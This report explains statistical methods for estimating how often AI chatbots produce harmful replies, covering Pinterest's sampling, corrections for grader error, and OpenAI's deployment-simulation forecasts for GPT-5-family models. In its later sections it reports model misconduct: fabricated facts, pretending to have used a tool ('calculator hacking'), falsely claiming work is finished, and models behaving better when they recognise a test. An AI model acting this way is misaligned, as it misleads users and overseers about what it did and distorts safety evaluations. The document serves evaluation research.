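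Each high-risk reply then has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and each other reply has a 1 in 990 chance. Inverse-probability weighting gives each sampled reply a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a harmful reply counts as 10 if it is from the high-risk group and 990 if it is not. On average, the sample contains 80 harmful replies from the high-risk group and 0.2 from the rest. The average estimate is therefore 80 × 10 + 0.2 × 990, or about 1,000, which matches the true number of harmful replies.

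The estimate is right on average even if the risk scores are poor, provided that every reply has some chance of selection, but it can still be far off on a single day. The sample has an 82% chance of containing none of the 200 harmful replies with low scores, which would make the estimate about 8 per 100,000. If the sample contains one of them, the estimate rises to about 18 per 100,000.

| Plan | High-risk labels | Other labels | Harmful replies found, on average | Standard error per 100,000 |
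|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 19,800 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Half on high-risk replies | 10,000 | 10,000 | 80 | 4.5 |
| A sixth on high-risk replies | 3,333 | 16,667 | 27 | 3.8 |

Using half the labels on high-risk replies finds 40 times as many harmful replies as a random sample, but reduces the standard error by only about a third. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 harmful replies that the classifier put in the low-risk group. Moving labels back to that group finds fewer harmful replies but gives a better estimate. A better classifier would help more. If it put 950 of the 1,000 harmful replies in the high-risk group, an even split of labels would give a standard error of 2.4.

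### Pinterest's daily measurements

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the image-sharing service Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Each item gets a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

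Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so doubling an item's views or its risk score roughly doubles its chance of selection. A higher γ makes the scores matter more, and ε is a small positive number that gives every item some chance. Dividing an item's weight by the sum of all weights gives p, its chance of selection in each draw. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the estimate is

prevalence = sum of (views × label / p) ÷ sum of (views / p)

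where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and both sums are over the sampled items.

The risk scores affect only which items get labels, so a less accurate classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in a simulation, the 95% interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

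In three policy areas, sampling by score and views found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so the evidence on precision comes from the simulation, where the true violation rate was 0.48%. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, as much as collecting 3.4 times as many labels. Raising γ to 2 narrowed it by a further 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with a tiny chance of being selected dominated the estimate.

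The same sample can be used to estimate the rate for each country or part of the app. Pinterest records how many of each sampled item's views came from each country and each part of the app. To get a country's rate, it replaces total views with that country's views in both sums. A chatbot developer could do the same with languages and harm categories. But if the sample contains 27 harmful replies and a tenth of them are in one language, the estimate for that language depends on about three replies.

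### Reusing labels across groups

Pinterest also runs about 100 experiments a day that it wants rates for, which is too many to label separately. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe its solution. They sort items into buckets by risk score and use the daily labelled sample to estimate the violation rate in each bucket. For any group of users, they then calculate

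prevalence = sum over buckets of (share of the group's views × violation rate)

This is bottom-up aggregation with score buckets as the cells. Only the buckets' shares differ between groups, and Pinterest can read those from its logs without new labels.

In about 300 checks against labelled samples, the method's 95% interval contained the labelled estimate 92% of the time. Coverage slightly below 95% is unsurprising because the labelled estimates also have sampling error.

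The method did less well in an experiment that removed items with high risk scores. For one category, the labelled samples showed a 19% fall in prevalence and the bucket method showed 27%. For another, the falls were 24% and 36%. Xu and colleagues say all the bucket estimates fall within the labelled samples' intervals, but one, 0.87%, is below the corresponding interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. The bucket method may have overestimated the falls because users saw similar items with slightly lower scores in place of the removed ones, which would raise the violation rates in the lower buckets. A developer that uses the same classifier to block replies and to measure prevalence could overestimate the benefit of blocking in the same way.

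The method also assumes that a score means the same thing in every group. Xu and colleagues found that this assumption works well for countries, but they warn that images with the same score may be AI-generated more often in art than in home decor. For a chatbot, the same score could mean different things in English and Swahili. Its meaning could also change with each new model, so the developer would need new labels after every release.

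### Error reductions at fixed label budgets

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines risk scores with stratification. The method divides items into groups and chooses items to label from each group in proportion to its size, favouring high-risk items within the group. The paper tests how accurately this method estimates a classifier's error rate. The table shows how many times smaller the mean squared error was than with a random sample of the same size.

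| Data | True error rate | Labels | Groups only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Images of digits | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |

A figure of 6.32 means that 500 labels were as useful as about 3,160 random ones. On the breast cancer data, the scores alone did worse than random sampling, but combining them with groups did better than random sampling. But on another set of digits, with 80 labels, the combination scored 2.20, lower than the 3.44 for the scores alone. The lowest error rate in these tests is 44 times the chatbot's rate of 10 per 100,000, so they don't show how well the method works for very rare failures.

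Simple designs may provide most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu and colleagues divided responses into ten score bands and sampled each band in proportion to its size. Using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%. But they were estimating common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer.

### False alarms

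All these methods rely on correct labels. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The share that it flags overall is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

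true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In 100,000 replies, the grader flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so the observed rate is 109 per 100,000. The correction recovers the true rate only if the developer knows the specificity almost exactly. With an estimate of 99.88% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate would be −12 per 100,000.

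*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language model graders and includes a confidence interval. For rare failures, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. If the developer estimates it from 10,000 harmless replies, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 35 per 100,000, more than three times the true rate. Reducing the standard error to 2 per 100,000 would take about 3 million harmless replies. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a specificity based on three labels made three of four corrected rates negative.

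Pinterest normally reports uncorrected rates. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 10 violations per 100,000, that threshold is just 1 in 100,000.

It would be cheaper to have people check every reply that the grader flags. With 20,000 labels split evenly between high-risk and low-risk replies, the grader would flag about 72 harmful replies and 20 harmless ones, so people would read only about 92. Checking these flags matters most in the low-risk group, where a single false alarm counts as 990 harmful replies and adds almost 10 per 100,000 to the estimate.

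Checking flagged replies doesn't find the harmful ones that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for customer transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of known types of fault. It concludes that a flagged rate near zero from such a grader gives almost no information about the true rate. Graders also differ in how many violations they catch. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, the share of violations that individual language models caught ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above. A developer that changes graders could therefore mistake the difference between them for a change in misuse.

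### Graders that are less accurate in some languages

The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate everywhere. In the following example, harmful replies are equally common in both languages, but the grader is less accurate in Swahili.

| | English | Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful replies | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 87% |
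| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.019% |
| Flagged replies | 17.1 | 10.6 | 27.7 |
| Corrected using the overall accuracy | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Without correction, the estimated total is almost three times too high, and Swahili appears to account for 38% of harmful replies instead of 10%. Using the grader's overall accuracy to correct the estimates for both languages fixes the total but makes the split between languages less accurate, because it attributes every harmful reply to Swahili. The developer would have to measure the grader's accuracy separately in each language, or have people who read the language check the flagged replies.

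The same problem arises between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one measurement of a grader's accuracy for several models assumes that the grader makes the same errors on all of them. A new model could break this assumption if its harmful details are buried in long, cautious answers.

### From posts to chats

Inverse-probability weighting works for both images and chatbot replies. With replies, the developer doesn't need to weight by views, which can reach a million for an image, because a reply usually has only one reader.

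Chats are also harder to measure because a chatbot writes a new reply each time, whereas a platform can label a popular image once and apply the label to every view. Angell and colleagues found that only a few of the replies to a request may be harmful, so the developer has to label the replies people received, not just the requests. The grader may also need to read the earlier conversation, since a harmless-looking answer can complete a harmful plan.

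Skilled attackers may evade the classifier as well as the model's safeguards. Their conversations would then be in the low-risk group, which the developer samples at the lowest rate. If the developer also leaves out deleted conversations and banned accounts, the estimate could miss much of the worst misuse.

Harmful content is also rare, so estimating its prevalence precisely can take many labels. In one policy area, Pinterest labels 50,000 items a day and can detect a 6% change in prevalence from one week to the next. By its formula, this requires a daily standard error of about 4%, and therefore at least 600 violations in each day's sample. If a chatbot developer used risk scores to raise the share of harmful replies in its sample from 10 to 100 per 100,000, it would need about 600,000 labels a day for the same precision. Most developers could accept less precision, since a twofold difference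 in prevalence matters more than a 6% difference in deciding whether a model is safe.

### What AI developers publish

Many disclosures give counts but not the total usage behind them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation between January and June 2026. More misuse, more users or better detection could each raise this number. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes counts of notices and moderation actions, and one piece of content can lead to several actions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that the company disrupted, which it notes "aren't typical misuse".

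Anthropic has published rates for a different kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They found that 0.076% of conversations, or 76 per 100,000, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. This rate is per conversation, not per turn. It also isn't a misuse rate, because the first screening step removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

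Rates in the study varied widely between kinds of use. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for this harm or either of two related ones, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The study's confidence intervals cover sampling error but not grader error. If the grader wrongly labeled 0.05% of conversations as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

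OpenAI publishes the shares of ChatGPT messages by type of use, such as expressing feelings, with figures up to September 2026. Because these categories describe uses rather than harms, they are of limited help in weighting harm categories by traffic.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides more useful weights by estimating how often three mental health topics come up. It also reports how much an update to GPT-5 reduced bad replies, both on difficult tests and in real traffic. The fall in test failures below comes from the scores it gives for the old and new models.

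| Topic | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 94% | 80% |

The message shares could be used directly as traffic weights, though OpenAI warns that its detection of such rare conversations produces false positives and that the estimates may change materially. The user shares are three to seven times as high, so confusing the two would give a very different rate. OpenAI reports only relative reductions in bad replies, which aren't enough to calculate how many remain.

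The last two columns show how well a new model's rate can be forecast by scaling the old model's rate by the improvement in test results. For psychosis and mania, the forecast based on the tests is that 11% of the bad replies would remain, but OpenAI estimates that 35% did, so the forecast would have been about three times too low. It would also have been about three times too low for emotional reliance. It would have been close for suicide and self-harm, though the fall in real traffic there also reflects other new safeguards.

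## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A developer who forecasts a new model's misuse rate from its safety test results has to guess how much the tests exaggerate that rate. The developer can avoid the guess by having the unreleased model answer real messages that people sent to the old one, a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how three GPT-5 models would behave in ChatGPT, then compared both these forecasts and forecasts based on safety tests with the rates after release.

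### How deployment simulation works

The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It deletes everything after each sampled message and has the new model write the next reply. A grader labels each reply. If 20 of 200,000 new replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 10 per 100,000 turns.

This amounts to a bottom-up estimate that doesn't require anyone to define cells or guess traffic weights. Common requests appear often in the sample and rare ones seldom, and their difficulty is realistic because the requests are real. The sample also includes ordinary conversations about recipes and spreadsheets, which test sets leave out.

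Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of the samples from each group of conventional tests but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

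The method simulates one reply at a time, so it misses how users would react to the new model's answers, although simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. It also can't measure very rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and use through other companies' software. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, and people who want to hide what they are doing may prefer some of the excluded channels.

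A GPT-5 grader checked for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are the model's own misconduct, such as inventing facts or pretending to have used a tool. These don't count towards a misuse rate, but forecasts of them also help test the method.

### Forecasting from difficult tests

The rival forecast starts from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult prompts from real conversations. For each of the nine disallowed-content categories that the set covers, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

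log(rate in production) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

"Production" means real use after release. The slope, α, measures how much the real rate changes with the test failure rate. If α is 1, doubling the test failure rate doubles the forecast, and the constant, β, accounts for how rare such requests are and how difficult the prompts are, so the developer doesn't have to measure either. Putting GPT-5.4's test failure rate into the equation gives its forecast.

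The table shows three of the nine categories, with production rates per 100,000 turns.

| Model | Hate, test | Hate, production | Sexual content, test | Sexual content, production | Non-violent wrongdoing, test | Non-violent wrongdoing, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 5.4% | 69.4 | 11.4% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 6.6% | 53.0 | 16.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 3.9% | 88.7 | 7.7% | 13.2 |
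| GPT-5.4, forecast | 5.7% | 18.6 | 6.7% | 53.9 | 0.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4, actual | | 39.0 | | 110.2 | | 11.4 |

For hate, the slope is only about 0.16, so doubling the test failure rate would raise the forecast by about 12%. For sexual content, the slope is about −1 because the earlier models that did worse on the test did better in production. GPT-5.4's test result was worse, so the forecast was for an improvement in production, but the real rate was twice the forecast.

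For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the slope is a sensible 0.8. But GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt, so the line forecast a rate far below any that OpenAI had seen, and the real rate was 16 times the forecast. The extremism forecast was worse, at 0.1 against a real rate of 4.6, because no model had failed any of the test prompts. Jeffreys smoothing gave each model a small positive failure rate, but these rates could differ only if the models were tested on different numbers of prompts, so the slope was meaningless.

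Three points are very few for fitting a slope and an intercept. A developer with more releases could fit better lines, or use partial pooling to draw the slopes of different categories together. Partial pooling would probably have prevented the negative slope for sexual content.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Factor error compares the forecast with the actual rate by dividing the larger number by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have a factor error of 1.5. The measure is easy to interpret and treats rare and common categories alike, but it doesn't account for chance affecting small counts more.

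For their formal comparisons, Williams and colleagues used a likelihood score, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. If the forecast is p and the grader flags K of N sampled turns, the loss per turn is

loss = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

A lower loss is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest loss on average. For a rare failure with a true rate of q, forecasting half of q adds about 0.19q to the loss, and forecasting double adds about 0.31q. The same proportional error therefore adds 100 times as much loss in a category with 300 failures per 100,000 turns as in one with 3. A twofold overestimate also adds more loss than a twofold underestimate, although a safety team would usually worry more about the underestimate.

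### The registered predictions

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before OpenAI released the model. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

The hypotheses were that the simulation would have a lower average loss than either assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue or using the lines fitted to Challenging Prompts. The table gives one-sided p-values, and a small value is evidence for the simulation.

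| Forecasts | Against previous rates (20 categories) | Against Challenging Prompts (9 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April 20, with later corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One was a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which was 267.7 per 100,000, not 74. The simulation had forecast a rate of 127.2 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 322.3, so the forecast was closer than the miscopied rate but further off than the correct one. Before this one number was corrected, the simulation was more accurate than the previous rates on average across all 20 categories. Afterwards, it was less accurate.

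Both corrections weakened the case for the team's own method, which makes them easier to trust. But Williams and colleagues say the final result against Challenging Prompts isn't confirmatory, because they changed the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, weren't significantly better than either alternative.

### What the forecasts got right

The simulation was best at predicting which way a rate would move. Across nine categories and three releases, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

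Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the tests showed no failures before or after and the team counted the tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median factor error of 1.5 and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Across all 20 categories and three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, and any forecast that separated common categories from rare ones would correlate well.

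For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower loss than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. It had a lower loss than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but a slightly higher loss on average. The previous model's rates are a strong baseline because the rates in many categories hardly changed. The simulation had the lower loss in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this pattern to choose between the two methods because it doesn't know before release which categories will change.

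The simulation did somewhat better on misuse than on the model's own misconduct. Its forecasts were more accurate than the previous rates in seven of the nine disallowed-content categories covered by Challenging Prompts, all except harassment and self-harm. It did worst against the previous rates on fabricated facts and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

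Doing a sum in a browser harmed nobody, but the same software produced the misuse forecasts. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product. After release, the team could separate the two by also having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations:

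- traffic error compares GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated rate on its own conversations
- environment error compares its simulated rate on its own conversations with its actual rate

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the simulation on the new model's own conversations gives 20, and the actual rate is 60. The traffic error is then a factor of 2, the environment error is a factor of 3, and the full error is a factor of 6. If the actual rate were 10, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be right by luck.

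Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since fixed.

Tool use is harder to simulate because a model in a simulation can't safely send emails or change files, and a web search may return different results from one week to the next. In a separate experiment on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, a second model simulated the tools' responses. A judge comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

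The traffic error may be small partly because the GPT-5 models are so similar. A model with a major new ability could attract kinds of requests that are rare in old conversations. Traffic also changes without a new model. In the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the model during those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, instead of the long period they used.

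### Adding up nine categories

Williams and colleagues don't combine their categories into an overall rate, but one can be calculated from their published figures. The table gives rates per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4 for the nine categories that have all three forecasts. The totals and the last column were calculated for this report and are not results from the paper.

| Category | Actual | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Previous rates | Actual total split by previous shares |
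|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 107.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 68.1 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 30.4 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 16.2 |
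| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Total | 274.2 | 207.8 | 167.8 | 225.5 | 274.2 |

All three forecasts of the total were too low, by a factor of 1.32 for the simulation, 1.63 for Challenging Prompts and 1.22 for the previous rates. The simplest method, using the previous rates, came closest.

The simulation's total is 66.4 too low, and harassment, sexual content and hate account for 58.9 of this. Its errors didn't cancel because six categories were too low and only two were too high. For Challenging Prompts, sexual content alone accounts for more than half of the shortfall, because of the line with the negative slope.

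A total can also look reasonable when the forecast for a small category is badly wrong. The simulation's forecast for extremism was 1.3, which was 3.5 times too low but added only 3.3 to the total shortfall. That forecast corresponds to about two flagged replies in 200,000, so chance may explain part of the error. The Challenging Prompts forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 16 times too low but added only 10.7.

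The simulation did worst on the total because it got the direction of change wrong in the two largest categories, sexual content and harassment. It predicted the direction correctly in the other seven categories, but its simulated total fell by 6% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the actual total rose by 22%. Counting correct directions weights every category equally, but larger categories contribute more to an overall misuse rate.

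The same sums for the earlier releases show a similar pattern.

| New model | Actual total | Simulation | Previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 232.9 | 182.0 | 194.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 225.0 | 141.2 | 232.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 274.2 | 207.8 | 225.5 |

GPT-5.2's total appears as both 225.0 and 225.5 because the forecasts use smoothed rates. The simulation's forecasts were too low for all three releases, by 22%, 37% and 24%, and the previous rates were closer each time. Three releases are too few to show that the simulation will keep forecasting too low, but a developer could try correcting for the error. The actual totals for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were 1.28 and 1.59 times the simulated ones. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast by the geometric mean of these factors, 1.43, gives 297, which is 8% too high. This calculation uses hindsight, and the factor would need re-estimating whenever the simulation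 software changed.

These totals can count a reply more than once, because one reply can carry several labels, so they are not exact misuse rates. The share of turns with at least one of the nine kinds of disallowed content could be from 110.2 to 274.2 per 100,000. They also leave out two disallowed-content categories that had no Challenging Prompts forecasts. One of these, encouraging emotional reliance on the model, had an actual rate of 32.1, compared with a simulated rate of 10.6.

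### Splitting the actual total

The last column of the nine-category table tests the top-down method under ideal conditions, by dividing the actual total for GPT-5.4 in the same proportions as GPT-5.2's failures. No developer could have done this before release, when the best available total was 225.5.

Even when the total is exactly right, the method divides it poorly among categories whose share of failures changed. It gives 21.8 instead of 39.0 for hate, where GPT-5.4 had become worse, and 30.4 instead of 15.9 for violent wrongdoing, where it had improved. The method works well for sexual content, harassment and graphic violence, whose shares stayed about the same. The median factor error across the nine categories is 1.42, slightly worse than the 1.38 from using the previous rates unchanged.

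Splitting the actual total by the simulation's shares brings hate to 33.1 and violent wrongdoing to 21.0, both much closer to the actual values. But harassment falls to 48.2, well below the actual 63.4. The median factor error improves to 1.32, while the number of harmful replies assigned to the wrong category barely changes, from 27 to 26 per 100,000 turns. Estimating the total and estimating the shares are separate problems, and this evidence suggests that the simulation helps more with the shares of categories that change.

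### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can run the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

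This approach is more direct than multiplying benchmark failure rates by WildChat's category frequencies, because the same conversations provide both the requests and their difficulty. There is also evidence of its accuracy, which the reweighted benchmarks lack.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In 95% of cases, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 turns from 1 in 100,000, but not to tell whether a new release has doubled a rate. Finding no failures in 100,000 conversations rules out only rates above about 3 per 100,000, by the rule of three.

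WildChat's age is an obvious weakness. People wrote its messages in 2023 and 2024 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. The estimates were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. (The post also gives an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misconduct categories, so it must have averaged the two figures in different ways.)

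All six are forms of misconduct by the model, so this result doesn't mean that WildChat is an equally poor guide to hate or harassment. The result suggests that old chats would also be a bad guide to misuse of coding agents, such as requests to break into a computer system, but the study didn't test this.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to judge misconduct. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misconduct categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The grader didn't need it to judge disallowed content, which is visible in the reply.

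Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with a GPT-5.4 judge checking for any misaligned behaviour. They had no production rates from the other developers, so the accuracy figures apply only to OpenAI's models. WildChat may suit those models unusually well, since its conversations were with earlier OpenAI models.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts how often GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, will produce disallowed content, such as 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns. The forecast for sexual content is about 70 per 100,000, 40% higher than the simulated rate of about 50 for GPT-5.5. The forecast for harmful mental health replies is about 40% lower than GPT-5.5's simulated rate. No other change was statistically significant.

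On the difficult tests, failures on prompts about gore rose from 20% to 29% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while failures on sexual content fell from 5.6% to 5.2%. A developer would have worried about gore based on these tests, but about sexual content based on the simulation. Production rates measured with the same graders after release would show which concern was justified.

To check the quality of its simulation, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in its own conversations and compared the results with its real replies. The median factor error was 1.2. The card also shows how much error to expect from chance alone. If the simulated and real rates were equal, about 90% of factor errors would be below

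e^(1.645/√k), where 1/k = 1/(flagged real replies) + 1/(flagged simulated replies)

With 20 flagged replies in each sample, k is 10 and the limit is about 1.7. With 200 in each, it is about 1.2.

Passing this check on the old model doesn't guarantee a good forecast for the new one. GPT-5.2's simulated rates, apparently based on its own conversations, also had a median factor error of 1.2 across the nine categories, and their total was within 2% of the actual one. The forecast for GPT-5.4 had a median factor error of 1.5 in the same categories, and its total was 24% too low.

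OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. It said it would prioritize such checks in future cards. Because of the same changes, the 8.6 for harassment isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 63.4, so the sevenfold difference isn't evidence that harassment has fallen. The card also merges hate and harassment in its difficult tests because the two categories overlapped.

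In the model safety section of its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results from difficult tests but no forecast of disallowed content in ChatGPT. It instead used deployment simulation to predict the model's misconduct in coding work for OpenAI employees. On 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge trying to tell real work from simulated work mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about risks inside the company, because outside users give its coding agent different work.
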